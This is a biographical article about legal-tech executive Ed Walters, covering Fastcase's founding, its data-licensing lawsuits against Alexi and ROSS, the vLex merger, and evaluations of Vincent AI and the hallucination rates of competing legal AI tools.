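# Ed Walters: a career in legal publishing and legal AI, from Fastcase to vLex and Clio

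## Education, government work, law practice and the founding of Fastcase

Ed Walters is an American lawyer who co-founded the online legal research company Fastcase in 1999 and was its chief executive for many years. He is now Vice President of Legal Innovation and Strategy at Clio, a company that began with practice management software, which law firms use to keep track of their matters, documents, time records and bills. Artificial Lawyer's *Ed Walters on Clio’s AI Capabilities After the vLex Deal* (2026) gives him that title. It appeared two months after Clio completed its purchase of vLex, which had merged with Fastcase. Clio's page *Meet our leadership team* lists his duties as working with global law firms and presenting Clio's vision to the world.

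### Legal research in 1999

American courts follow precedent, so a lawyer researching a point of law has to find the earlier opinions on it, read them, and check that no later court has undone them. Those opinions, together with statutes, regulations and court rules, are called primary law, as distinct from commentary on the law. The words of a judge's opinion are in the public domain, but publishers could charge for delivering them and for the research aids they added. Their editors wrote headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion that appear above it but are not part of it. Publishers also sold citators, which show how later cases have treated an earlier one, for example by overruling it.

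Westlaw and LexisNexis dominated the legal research market. In Legal Talk Network's *AALL 2019* (2019), a podcast interview with both Fastcase founders, Walters recalled that in 1999 the two services listed search results in a fixed order, highest court first and then newest to oldest. An old opinion could therefore appear far down the list even if every later judge had relied on it.

The services were expensive, but the firms that chose them often passed the charges on to their clients. In *For Fastcase founders, the message is*, a podcast article for the ABA Journal, Ward reports Walters's view that this arrangement made firms insensitive to the value of what they were buying.

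Two more terms, from a later period, are central to Walters's recent work. A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented case or a misdescribed ruling.

### Georgetown, the White House and Chicago

Most of the record of Walters's life before Fastcase comes from short biographies on the websites of employers, law schools and publishers. Their wording is so similar that they probably all derive from one text, so their agreement does little to confirm the details. CRC Press, which published a book Walters edited, gives the most complete dates.

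Walters grew up in Louisiana and moved to Washington for college. He earned an A.B. in government from Georgetown University in 1992 and was editor-in-chief of *The Hoya*, the college newspaper. He started working in the White House Office of Media Affairs in 1991, before graduating, then later moved to Presidential Speechwriting and left the White House in 1993. He told Legal Talk Network that he first came to the White House as a summer intern.

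Later introductions, among them Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2022), call him a former White House speechwriter. Walters describes his role more modestly, saying that he was 21 and the most junior person in the administration. In a story he tells from those years, he cut chief of staff John Sununu's changes from a speech, and Sununu came down the hall with it, shouting to know who Ed Walters was and what his agenda was, while Walters hid under his desk. Sununu stepped down as chief of staff in December 1991, so if the story is accurate, Walters was handling speeches within months of arriving.

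Walters also says that George H. W. Bush's administration appointed only two Democrats, himself and Robert Strauss, the ambassador in Moscow. This cannot be literally true, because federal law limits how many seats one party may hold on bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and presidents regularly fill some of those seats with members of the other party.

After leaving the White House, Walters worked for a small Washington public relations firm, which none of the biographies names. The Richmond Journal of Law and Technology describes him as the firm's lead account executive. Bush left office in January 1993 and Walters received his J.D. from the University of Chicago in 1996, so the job must have been brief if he spent the usual three years at law school. He was an editor of the law review at Chicago.

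### The 1995 comment on homelessness

In 1995, the law review published a comment (the American term for a student article) by Walters, "No Way Out: Eighth Amendment Protection for Do-or-Die Acts of the Homeless". As its subtitle indicates, the comment argues that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, protects homeless people from punishment for things they must do to stay alive.

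Whether the Amendment reaches that far depends on two Supreme Court cases. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Court threw out a conviction under a statute that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, holding that a state may not punish a person for a status. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for being drunk in public, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices held that *Robinson* protects only status, so a state may punish any act. Four dissenters would have barred punishment for a condition that a person is powerless to change. Justice Byron White voted to uphold the conviction because Powell had a home and had not shown that he was unable to stay off the streets that night, but he added that a chronic alcoholic with no home might be able to show this. White's reasoning and the dissent together provide five votes for the idea that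 a state may not punish some unavoidable acts, but the judgment alone provides no support for it.

Trial judges had begun to disagree about this before Walters wrote. A Miami judge accepted the argument for homeless plaintiffs in 1992. In 1994, a San Francisco judge rejected it and a Dallas judge accepted it, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the Dallas decision in 1995 because none of the plaintiffs had been convicted.

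Eleven years after the comment, a federal appeals court adopted much the same position. In *Jones v. City of Los Angeles* (2006), six people challenged an ordinance that banned sitting, lying or sleeping on any street or sidewalk at any hour, with a penalty of up to six months in jail. On Skid Row, where they lived, more than a thousand people had no bed each night. Judge Kim Wardlaw, writing for the majority of the Ninth Circuit panel, followed the five-vote reading of *Powell*. She reasoned that people have to sleep and these people had nowhere private to do it, so the city was punishing them for being homeless. The ruling applied only while homeless people outnumbered the beds. Judge Pamela Rymer dissented, arguing that the ordinance covered conduct, that homelessness comes and goes in a way addiction does not, and that nobody had proved that shelter was unavailable on the nights of the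 arrests.

The parties later settled, and the Ninth Circuit vacated the opinion at their joint request in *Edward Jones v. City of Los Angeles* (2007). Years later, the court returned to the same position in *Martin v. City of Boise*, barring criminal penalties for sleeping outside on public property when a person cannot obtain shelter. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), and cities may now punish even people who have no alternative to sleeping in public. *Grants Pass and the Pathology of the Criminal Law* (2025), an essay in the Washington University Law Review, urges advocates for the homeless to give up on the Eighth Amendment and look to other doctrines.

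Courts did adopt the position for a time, but it is doubtful that they took it from Walters. In the body of her opinion, Wardlaw cites two other law review articles on how to read *Powell*, by Kent Greenawalt and Robert Misner, and does not mention Walters's comment. Walters stayed involved with homelessness through charity work, and Georgetown Law lists him as a director of Gifts for the Homeless.

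### Covington & Burling

From 1996 to 1997 Walters clerked for Judge Emilio M. Garza of the Fifth Circuit, the court that had reversed the Dallas ruling. He then joined Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm, and worked in its Washington and Brussels offices. Clio's *About Ed Walters* says he gave corporate advice to software companies and sports leagues and worked on intellectual property litigation. It lists his clients as Microsoft, the drug companies Merck and SmithKline, the Business Software Alliance (a trade group), the National Football League and the National Hockey League. In Reach's 2019 interview for the North Carolina Bar Association, *Q&A With Fastcase CEO Ed Walters*, he calls himself a former patent litigator whose real job was "to tell stories about science for judges with liberal arts backgrounds". He also told Reach that he and his neighbor at the firm, Phil Rosenthal,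 had left almost exactly twenty years before, which puts their departure in about October 1999 and Walters's time there at not much more than two years.

### How the company began

Walters and Rosenthal told the founding story together in the Legal Talk Network interview, which Fastcase sponsored for its twentieth anniversary. Their time at Covington is well documented, but the details about the client, the books and the name come from their memories.

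Rosenthal had a doctorate in physics from Caltech and practiced patent, nuclear and telecommunications law. Late one night in early 1999, he said, he found Walters fuming by the printer because a "Fortune 5" client, one of the five largest American companies, had told him not to use Westlaw or Lexis for its research and to find something else. There were few alternatives, though Bob Ambrogi, the interviewer, pointed out that a few other companies had already tried to offer one. If the story is right, it also shows that law firms could not pass on the price of searches indefinitely, because a client would eventually object.

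For about six months they kept working as lawyers and spent nights and weekends on a prototype and a business plan. Rosenthal remembered making lists of why legal research was so hard and what they wanted to fix.

They also needed an electronic copy of the law. Anyone may copy a court opinion, but in 1999 a good digital copy of all of them was hard to get, and the obvious fallback was paper. One Friday, Rosenthal learned that Covington's library was throwing out a full set of the National Reporter System, the bound volumes that collect the opinions of the federal and state courts. Walters did not believe it until he saw staff pulling books off the shelves into a dumpster the size of a box truck. The two asked for the books. The librarians, Roberta Shaffer and David Mao, asked what two associates planned to do with them, and the pair said they were bibliophiles. The librarians agreed to let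 them have the set if they removed it by Monday.

They rented a U-Haul and a storage unit and spent the weekend moving books. While pushing a loaded library cart down the corridor, Rosenthal met the firm's managing partner, who said nothing. The number of volumes is 3,000 at one point in the interview and 4,000 at another. Neither founder said how many of the books were digitized for the Fastcase database, so they may have mattered more as a commitment than as a source of data. Shaffer and Mao, who both later served as Law Librarian of Congress, were the first people at the firm to hear the real plan, and Shaffer became the company's first adviser.

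By Walters's account, Fastcase got its name by accident. The two founders needed a domain name to move their prototype from a laptop to the web before a meeting with an outside investor. After hours of searching, they found one they both liked and decided to sleep on it, but in the morning neither could remember it. They registered fastcase.com as a placeholder, planning to switch when they remembered the other name, but they never did. Walters later looked up the address in an internet archive and concluded that a German open-source software company had let it lapse the night before they registered it.

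Progress after that was slow. The law firm Seyfarth, which interviewed Walters for its podcast, places the launch during the dot-com collapse, which began in 2000. Rosenthal recalled going to the law librarians' annual meeting, he thought in 2001, and handing out cards that invited people to register for a beta test that did not exist yet.

### The law as raw material

Walters argued in the same interview that legal publishers in 1999 treated the law as the product and charged customers to see documents such as Supreme Court opinions. He and Rosenthal wanted to treat the law as a raw material that everyone should have, and to sell the tools for working with it. This looked feasible because the opinions were public, so a newcomer could copy them without permission, and the web had made them cheap to deliver. Walters thought a duopoly in public law could not last under those conditions.

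Fastcase planned to publish only the primary law, without headnotes or annotations, which were the most expensive part of legal publishing. Software would do some of the work that editors did at other publishers. Walters says that the company's 1999 patent application covered sorting search results in different ways, ranking them by citation analysis (how other cases cite each one) and displaying them visually. He also says that nobody had sorted legal search results before, and that the application "charted a course for every legal research company in the world". The second claim is a founder's boast, made on a sponsored program. Ranking by citation was still a real change from listing cases by court and date, because a much-cited old case could now appear at the top.

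Walters estimated that this would give users 90–95% of the usefulness of legal research at a small fraction of the price. He offered no measurement, and usefulness would be hard to measure because it depends on the user. Headnotes matter little to a lawyer who already has the name of a case, but a lawyer new to a field may need them to find it. The missing 5–10% also matters more in some situations than in others, because the rest of the research is worth very little if a citator fails to show that a court has overruled the key case in a brief.

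When Ambrogi asked what still frustrated him about the product after twenty years, Walters named the citator. He maintained that an algorithm could eventually outperform the editors at that work, but Fastcase had by then also begun publishing treatises, and he said editorial work was "obviously not dead".

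## Fastcase's business and its disputes over who may use legal data

### Selling to bar associations

Fastcase first sold its service to individual lawyers. Rosenthal told Legal Talk Network that the company looked for subscribers at the annual meetings of state bar associations, then realized it could sell to the associations themselves. Under this arrangement, called a bar association benefit, the association pays Fastcase and all its members get the service. Rosenthal said this was when the company gained traction.

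Walters explained the appeal to bar associations by saying that a lawyer who paid $250 in dues received a research service that would otherwise cost $1,145 a year. Dues also had to cover a bar's other work, so Fastcase can hardly have received more than a fifth of its list price for each member. It could still make money, because one more user costs an online database very little and a single contract brought in a whole state's lawyers. Walters said the bars paid "well enough" to fund new development, but did not say how much.

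Fastcase had about 800,000 subscribers in 2016, more than 900,000 in 2019 and about 1.1 million in 2023. Twenty-seven state bars offered the service when Walters gave Ward the 800,000 figure. Rosenthal claimed in 2019 that three quarters of all lawyers had Fastcase through a bar. Based on the company's own count, the share was closer to two thirds, since the United States had roughly 1.35 million lawyers that year. Many subscribers probably used it rarely. Walters said users ran a million searches a week, which is little more than one per subscriber, and a single legal question can easily take a dozen searches.

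The company also sold subscriptions directly to law firms, and Walters said in 2019 that the largest firms were its fastest-growing group of customers. It gave away its phone and tablet apps. Rosenthal had been tempted to charge for them but later said Walters was "completely right" to want them free. Fastcase also sold data licences, contracts that let other companies use its database on stated terms, and later faced customers in court over them.

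### Software in place of editors

Fastcase relied mainly on citation ranking, which its founders had planned in 1999, rather than on editors. Users could sort results by how often later courts had cited each case. They could also see how often the other cases in the same results cited it, which helps when a case is famous for one point and the lawyer is researching another. The Interactive Timeline showed each result as a circle placed by date, with larger circles for cases cited more often.

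Citation counts undervalue new decisions, which have had no time to collect citations, and they count a court that criticizes a case the same as one that follows it. Lawyers therefore still need a citator, and Fastcase built an automatic one called Bad Law Bot. It searches opinions for citations noting that another court has overruled or reversed a case, then flags that case. It can miss a case that has lost its force if no later judge has yet said so in a citation, though an editor who reads the decision that undermined the case might notice.

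Walters had named the citator as Fastcase's weak point, but in the 2019 interview he objected to treating the traditional citators as the gold standard. He said good documentation showed that they mislabeled citations about 30% of the time. The law librarian Paul Hellyer had found in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018) that the LexisNexis and Westlaw citators missed or mislabeled about a third of negative treatments, meaning citations where a later court cast doubt on a case. These are the citations a lawyer most needs to know about, but they are a small share of the total, so Walters's figure overstates the overall error rate. Hellyer did not test Bad Law Bot, Fastcase's citator, so his finding is not evidence that it was better.

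### Acquisitions and investors

Fastcase later bought several companies, most of them outside its original business:

- Docket Alarm, which tracks and analyzes court dockets
- Law Street Media, a legal news site
- NextChapter, which makes software for preparing bankruptcy filings
- Judicata, a legal search company
- Casemaker, its long-time competitor in the bar association market, which merged into Fastcase at the end of 2020

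Walters said in the 2019 interview that Fastcase was expanding this way because Westlaw and LexisNexis had left room for it. He thought their parent companies were demanding too much profit and forcing the two services to cut back on publishing and news.

Fastcase had outside investment, although it is usually described as having paid for its growth out of its own revenue. When Fastcase merged with vLex in 2023, the investment firm Spencer Trask & Co. announced that it had been Fastcase's first institutional investor and was its largest shareholder. In the same announcement, Walters thanked the firm for supporting Fastcase's mission "from the beginning". Both accounts could be true if Fastcase raised money early and then grew on its revenue, but Spencer Trask did not disclose how much it had invested or how large its stake was.

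### Georgia's regulations

Before it merged with Fastcase, Casemaker had an exclusive deal with Georgia to publish the state's administrative rules and regulations. It sent Fastcase a takedown notice, and in 2016 Fastcase sued, asking a federal court to declare that it was free to publish the rules and regulations. Walters told Ward that the company sued instead of giving in or waiting for Casemaker to sue because it wanted a judge "to say what everyone knows: Public law is public law."

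The legal question was whether a state that picks an official publisher for its rules can also let that publisher stop others from copying them. The courts spent years on whether they could hear the case. The trial judge dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction, partly because Casemaker had not registered a copyright. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2018 but did not decide who may publish the regulations.

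The Supreme Court meanwhile took up another Georgia case. Georgia had sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal documents online, for copyright infringement after it posted the state's official annotated code. The dispute concerned the annotations, such as summaries of court decisions, which LexisNexis had written under contract for a state commission; the statutes themselves were free to copy. Discussing the case with Legal Talk Network before the ruling, Walters argued that "private publishers can't own public law", and he thought the trend was in his favor.

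In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Court ruled 5–4 against Georgia. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that legislators, like judges, cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. The commission was an arm of the legislature, so its annotations could not be copyrighted, even though they lack the force of law. Regulations do have that force, so they look like an easier case. The decision does not cover headnotes that private publishers write on their own account, because those publishers have no authority to make or interpret the law.

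About eight months later Fastcase and Casemaker merged, which removed the reason for their dispute over Casemaker's exclusive claim. Fastcase absorbed Casemaker and took over its contracts, one of which is now the subject of a separate lawsuit.

### The Alexi licence

On November 26, 2025, about two weeks after Clio completed its purchase of vLex and Fastcase, Fastcase sued Alexi, a legal AI company in Toronto. LawSites reported that the claims were breach of contract, trademark infringement and theft of trade secrets. Walters no longer ran Fastcase, so its arguments in court are not necessarily his, but he is one of the main figures in Alexi's account.

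In a contract dated December 6, 2021, Fastcase agreed to supply Alexi with American case law, updated daily. The opening clauses give the purpose as Alexi's "legal memos". At that time, customers sent Alexi a legal question, software found relevant passages, and staff checked the memo before it went out. The licence allows use for "internal research purposes" and forbids use for "commercial purposes" or any purpose "competitive with Fastcase". Another clause bars Alexi from selling, publishing, copying or distributing the data.

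Alexi then released fully automatic memos in October 2023, a chat service in February 2024 and a broader research platform in January 2025. In *Counter-Defendants’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Fastcase argues that these products broke the contract. Alexi's customers now do the research themselves by questioning a chatbot, and Fastcase says this use is no longer internal. Fastcase also says that Alexi keeps its own copies of millions of Fastcase's cases and shows their full text to users.

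In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Alexi replies that only its own software searches the data and that customers receive an analysis, as they always have. In a later filing, summarized in MLex's *Alexi says it never violated licensing agreement with Fastcase* (2026), the company points out that the contract does not require human research. It also says a Fastcase executive gave it permission by phone to display the cases.

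Neither side can rely on the licence's literal wording alone. Fastcase knew that Alexi sold its memos for profit, so a ban on every commercial use would have forbidden what the licence was for. The ban on copying has a similar problem, since Alexi could hardly use a data feed without storing it. But Alexi has to explain why its chief executive, Mark Doble, described the company in March 2024 as "increasingly a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers", which sounds like a competitor to Fastcase.

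Fastcase has also narrowed its objection to AI training. In its complaint, it treated using its data to train Alexi's commercial product as a breach. In its 2026 motion, it says training alone would not have broken the contract if Alexi had kept the resulting tool for its own staff to use in preparing memos.

Alexi has considerable evidence that Fastcase knew Alexi was using AI. In 2023 Doble received a Fastcase 50 award, which Walters created to honor legal innovators, for building an AI tool that answers legal questions in memo form. Alexi also says that Walters used the company as an example in materials for his law school course on robots. This evidence does not settle what Alexi's data licence permits.

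Alexi says the lawsuit was brought because Clio wanted to get rid of another clause in the contract. That clause lets any company that buys Alexi also buy Fastcase's whole collection of past cases, known as the backfile, "with no restrictions". The price is redacted, but Alexi describes it as nominal. Alexi says Clio discovered the clause just before agreeing to pay $1 billion for vLex.

Alexi says that Walters phoned Doble on October 20, 2025, while Walters was still vLex's chief strategy officer, and asked him to give up the option for nothing. When Doble asked why Alexi would agree to that, Walters conceded that it was a good point, according to Alexi's summary of Walters's sworn testimony. LawSites' *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit with Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026) describes counterclaims in which Alexi alleges that Walters also warned that "there would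 be trouble" if it refused. vLex sent a notice of breach seven days after the call. Alexi also says that, after the suit began, Walters told possible buyers of Alexi that they would not get Fastcase's data, although Fastcase now admits that the option outlasts the contract.

These are an opponent's allegations, and much of the evidence behind them is redacted. Fastcase, vLex and Clio deny that the breach claim was a pretext. They also argue that their motive is irrelevant, because a company may end a contract that the other side has broken even if it has business reasons for doing so. If the judge accepts that argument, Walters's phone call may have little bearing on whether Fastcase could end the contract.

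Fastcase stopped the daily updates in early December 2025, and Alexi asked the court for an emergency order restoring them. Judge Richard Leon refused on December 18. He found the claimed harm too speculative and did not consider who was likely to win, according to LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi’s Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025). Alexi filed its counterclaims in January 2026 and said it had laid off two-thirds of its staff. The counterclaims include an antitrust claim that Clio's purchase of vLex and Fastcase unlawfully reduced competition.

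Both sides have since asked Leon to decide the contract claims without a trial. LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) reported that he would hear arguments on July 8, 2026. The latest reported ruling still appears to be the refusal of the emergency order.

### ROSS and the Casemaker feed

Clio's second lawsuit over case law concerns ROSS Intelligence, an early AI research company. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in May 2020 for copying its headnotes, and ROSS closed its service on January 31, 2021. LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit has since sided with Thomson Reuters. ROSS is nevertheless trying to restart and wants its old supply of cases back.

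ROSS got that supply from Casemaker under a September 2017 licence. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reports that ROSS paid $900,000 for the database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new decisions. The update service renewed every three years unless ROSS cancelled it. ROSS asked Clio in June 2026 to resume the service, and Clio refused. On October 22 Clio asked a federal court in Virginia to declare that it owes ROSS no new cases. Clio does not challenge ROSS's rights in the cases ROSS already has.

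The disagreement is over what happened after ROSS closed. In February 2021 a Fastcase vice president wrote to ROSS's co-founder, Andrew Arruda, that Fastcase expected to "pause invoicing", and Arruda replied that things were "on pause for now". ROSS's lawyer says Arruda had reached an understanding with Fastcase executives, including Walters, that ROSS could pay what it owed when it restarted. By that account, the contract kept renewing and now runs until 2029.

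Clio denies that anyone at Casemaker or Fastcase agreed to suspend ROSS's obligations. It says the emails concerned only invoices, that the contract requires a signed document for any change, and that ROSS had stopped paying by mid-2020. The emails show that Fastcase was content not to bill a company that had shut down. They do not mention a promise to resume deliveries years later. The claim about Walters rests on a letter ROSS's lawyer wrote more than five years after the events.

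### Open law and restricted databases

Critics can quote Walters against the companies he has worked for. In 2017 he said Fastcase wanted to make law "like electric power", cheap, available almost everywhere and useful for powering other things. Alexi repeats the line in its counterclaims. In 2019 he complained to Legal Talk Network about companies that try to "pay wall off public law". In 2025 Fastcase sued a customer, partly for showing people the full text of court opinions.

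Fastcase replies that it licenses a product built from public law. Artificial Lawyer's *Fastcase (Part of Clio) Sues Alexi* reproduces the opening of the complaint, in which Fastcase says it spent decades and millions of dollars collecting the opinions, tagging them and putting them into a consistent format. Other companies remain free to do the same work. The law firm Proskauer notes that Fastcase makes no copyright claim, because copyright does not protect the content. Fastcase relies instead on Alexi's promises in the contract and on the argument that its method of compiling the database is a trade secret. Proskauer leaves open whether a contract can restrict AI training on public domain material.

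This reply distinguishes the Alexi case from the one in Georgia. There, Casemaker tried to stop a rival that had taken no licence from it, and a win would have given it control over the text of the regulations. Fastcase is trying to hold a customer to an agreement, and if it wins, everyone else can still copy the same opinions from the courts. The reply is more convincing for the tags and formatting than for the display of opinions, because a reader who opens a case on Alexi's site sees mainly the judge's words, which nobody owns.

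It also matters whether other companies can realistically build their own database. Alexi says that only Westlaw, LexisNexis and Fastcase have comprehensive ones, and that of the three, only Fastcase regularly licensed its data to independent AI companies. Fastcase answers that LexisNexis also supplies law to AI companies, citing LexisNexis's partnership with the legal AI company Harvey. Harvard Law School has scanned about 6.7 million opinions and released them for free, but Alexi puts Fastcase's collection at some 15 million, and a research service also needs each day's new decisions.

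Under Walters, Fastcase supplied such companies, which was closer to his principles than refusing to license the data would have been. According to Alexi, Clio does not intend to license the data to competitors. Such a policy would be lawful if the antitrust claim fails, and it would fit the view that the database is a product. It would be much harder to reconcile with Walters's 2019 comments to Legal Talk Network that making the law more public would create new competitors to Fastcase and that "everyone's going to be better off".

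## vLex, Vincent AI and Clio

### The 2023 merger

Fastcase merged with vLex on April 4, 2023. vLex, which the brothers Lluís and Angel Faus had founded in Barcelona in 2000, sold access to the law of more than 100 countries. It was weak in the United States, where it got its cases and statutes from Casemaker and then, after Fastcase absorbed Casemaker, from Fastcase. The two companies therefore already had a close working relationship.

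Oakley Capital, a London private equity firm, had bought a majority stake in vLex the previous September. Oakley and Bain Capital Credit invested an undisclosed sum in the combined company, vLex Group. Lluís Faus became its chief executive and Walters became chief strategy officer.

Walters described the deal to LawSites as a merger of equals and predicted "the beginning of the end" of the Westlaw and LexisNexis duopoly. Paul Hastings (2023), the law firm that advised vLex, announced an "acquisition of Fastcase". "Acquisition" fits the facts better. Both pairs of founders got seats on the board, but the new group took vLex's name, its chief executive came from vLex, and vLex's majority owner supplied part of the new money.

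AI was one of the main reasons for the deal, which came four months after the release of ChatGPT. Merken's *Fastcase, vLex merger accelerates investment into legal AI* reports Walters's argument that it would always make sense to train legal models on legal data instead of the open web. The merged library held more than a billion documents, and he called it "the ultimate training data set for legal AI". The company planned to train its own products on the library and license it to others for the same purpose. The licensing plan is hard to reconcile with Alexi's claim that Clio, which now owns the library, does not intend to license the data to competitors.

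vLex's AI assistant, Vincent AI, uses the company's library by giving a model relevant documents to read each time someone asks a question, without changing the model itself. In a March 2025 podcast interview carried by Legal Tech Monitor, Walters said the merger had rested on the idea that models would become "something of a commodity" and that structured data would set companies apart. His public case in 2023 had emphasized training much more. The two ideas are in tension, since a company that expects models to be interchangeable has less reason to train its own.

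### How Vincent AI answers a question

vLex launched Vincent in 2018 as a tool that read a lawyer's document and found related law. In October 2023 it began testing a version rebuilt with generative AI at a small number of law firms. Walters and a colleague, Damien Riehl, demonstrated it to LawSites the day before the release.

The new version used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first searches a document collection and then has a model answer from what it found. A question went through these steps:

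1. The lawyer typed a question in ordinary language and chose a jurisdiction.
2. Vincent turned the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searched vLex's database for documents with similar vectors. A search like this can find a case that discusses the same issue in different words.
3. It scored each document by how well it answered the question and showed only those that scored above 70%.
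4. A large language model wrote a memo based on the documents found, with a short summary, a discussion of the authorities, and links to them.
5. A panel beside the memo listed each source with its score and its most relevant passage. The lawyer could uncheck a source and have Vincent redo the analysis without it.

Vincent could also generate arguments for or against a proposition, compare the law of several jurisdictions, and find authorities relevant to an uploaded brief. Walters called it "glass box" AI because users could see what its answers were based on.

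He also made a much larger claim to LawSites, that the method "solves the hallucination problem" because its answers could come only from the list of search results. vLex's press release promised "no hallucinations". In the ABA Journal's *vLex releases new generative AI legal assistant*, Walters said that a New York lawyer sanctioned for citing cases ChatGPT invented would have found the answer he was looking for, supported by actual cases, if he had used Vincent. But the lawyer was looking for cases to save a claim his client had filed too late, and the judge dismissed it, so with accurate research he would probably have learned that he was going to lose.

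### Why searching first does not end hallucination

Walters was close to right about invented cases. A tool that links each citation to a document in its own database will seldom cite a case that does not exist. It can still give a false answer if the search misses the controlling case or the model misdescribes a case the search found.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains why the search is difficult. Most retrieval systems look for similar text, but an opinion that closely matches a question can be useless because a higher court has since changed the rule. In the paper's tests, the LexisNexis assistant, Lexis+ AI, answered an abortion question with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that was still good law, but relied on a passage describing *Casey*. A citator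 can catch some of these errors. Vincent's citator, Cert, covered only certain states when the 2023 version came out.

Other errors came from misreading the right document. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who takes back collateral has recovered part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without mentioning that Missouri's highest court had struck it down, although the answer cited that decision.

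Even when given retrieved documents, the model can still draw on the large amount of law in its training data. Where an exception applies, it may state the general rule instead, because the general rule appears far more often in that data. A lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real case, and has to read it to discover the mistake.

### Tests of Vincent and its competitors

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4 on 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them by how badly the products did, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six,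 and the Westlaw tool on one in three. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

They did not test Vincent, so its rate could have been better or worse. But they observed that the Westlaw tool gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, and so had more chances to say something false. This is relevant to Vincent because it writes whole memos.

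*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on Vincent itself. It reports a randomized trial held in October 2024 with law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the research. Reports on the 2025 working paper give the number of students as 127, while Clio gives 137 for the published version.

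Each student did six assignments typical of a junior associate's work, such as a client email, a legal memo and a nondisclosure agreement. They were randomly assigned to do two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and the graders did not know which had been used for each assignment. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and it had no legal database. The figures below come from the working paper, as reported in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

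| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four assignments where it helped | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Vincent made the students faster and their work clearer and better organized. It did not reliably improve their accuracy, which fell on one assignment. The model without a legal database improved the quality of their work more, including the depth of the legal analysis in three assignments. This is some evidence against the view that legal data matters most.

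vLex made a good deal of the hallucination counts. In vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), the company announced that Vincent had produced "even fewer than humans". That rests on three hallucinations against four, in roughly 250 pieces of work each, and a difference of one could easily be luck. Even a split of 3 to 11 would turn up by chance about 6% of the time if the two tools were equally prone to error. The students could also correct what the tools gave them, so the trial did not measure how often Vincent itself was wrong.

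vLex's *Vincent AI* product page advertises "3.67× more reliability than leading LLMs" and a productivity gain of at least 38%. The first figure appears to be 11 divided by 3, and to come from a comparison with a single 2024 model. In the working paper, 38% was the smallest of Vincent's statistically significant gains, and one of the six assignments showed no significant gain.

In February 2025, three law librarians in Southern California compared Vincent, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI on three research questions. Most of what is public about the results comes from Walters, in Artificial Lawyer's *vLex Does Well At ‘AI Smackdown’ + Ed Walters Interview* (2025). The panel rated all three products positively for accuracy and gave Vincent the best mark for depth. On a question about a California law on reproductive loss leave, only Vincent found a newer regulation that, in Walters's account, "changed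 the answer completely". If so, the other two products got one of the three questions wrong and still received good marks for accuracy. Either the regulation mattered less than Walters thought or the panel graded generously. Three questions are also too few to rank the products.

That same month, the testing company Vals AI published a report comparing Vincent and other AI tools with lawyers on tasks such as summarizing documents and extracting information from them. Walters said that Vincent matched or beat the lawyers in four of its five areas, and that these were not its strongest tasks because they did not use vLex's library. Vals then tested legal research, where the library should have helped. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew Vincent before the results came out in October 2025. A spokesperson said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s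 Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part either, so the results included none of the three largest AI legal research platforms. The products that stayed in, including Alexi, scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 71% for the lawyers.

All of these results describe products that have since changed. The most recent independent evidence on Vincent appears to be the journal version of the randomized trial, which describes the tool as it was in October 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, but they still make some. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

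### Walters on checking the output

By 2025 Walters was describing Vincent more cautiously, without the earlier claim that the technology had solved the problem. He said in the March podcast that its results were "first draft answers, not last draft answers", and that a lawyer had to read the cases and statutes behind them, as they would check a star associate's work. He thought the last steps of any legal matter should always be left to human judgment. Riehl had said "trust but verify" at the 2023 demonstration, so vLex was never telling lawyers to skip the check.

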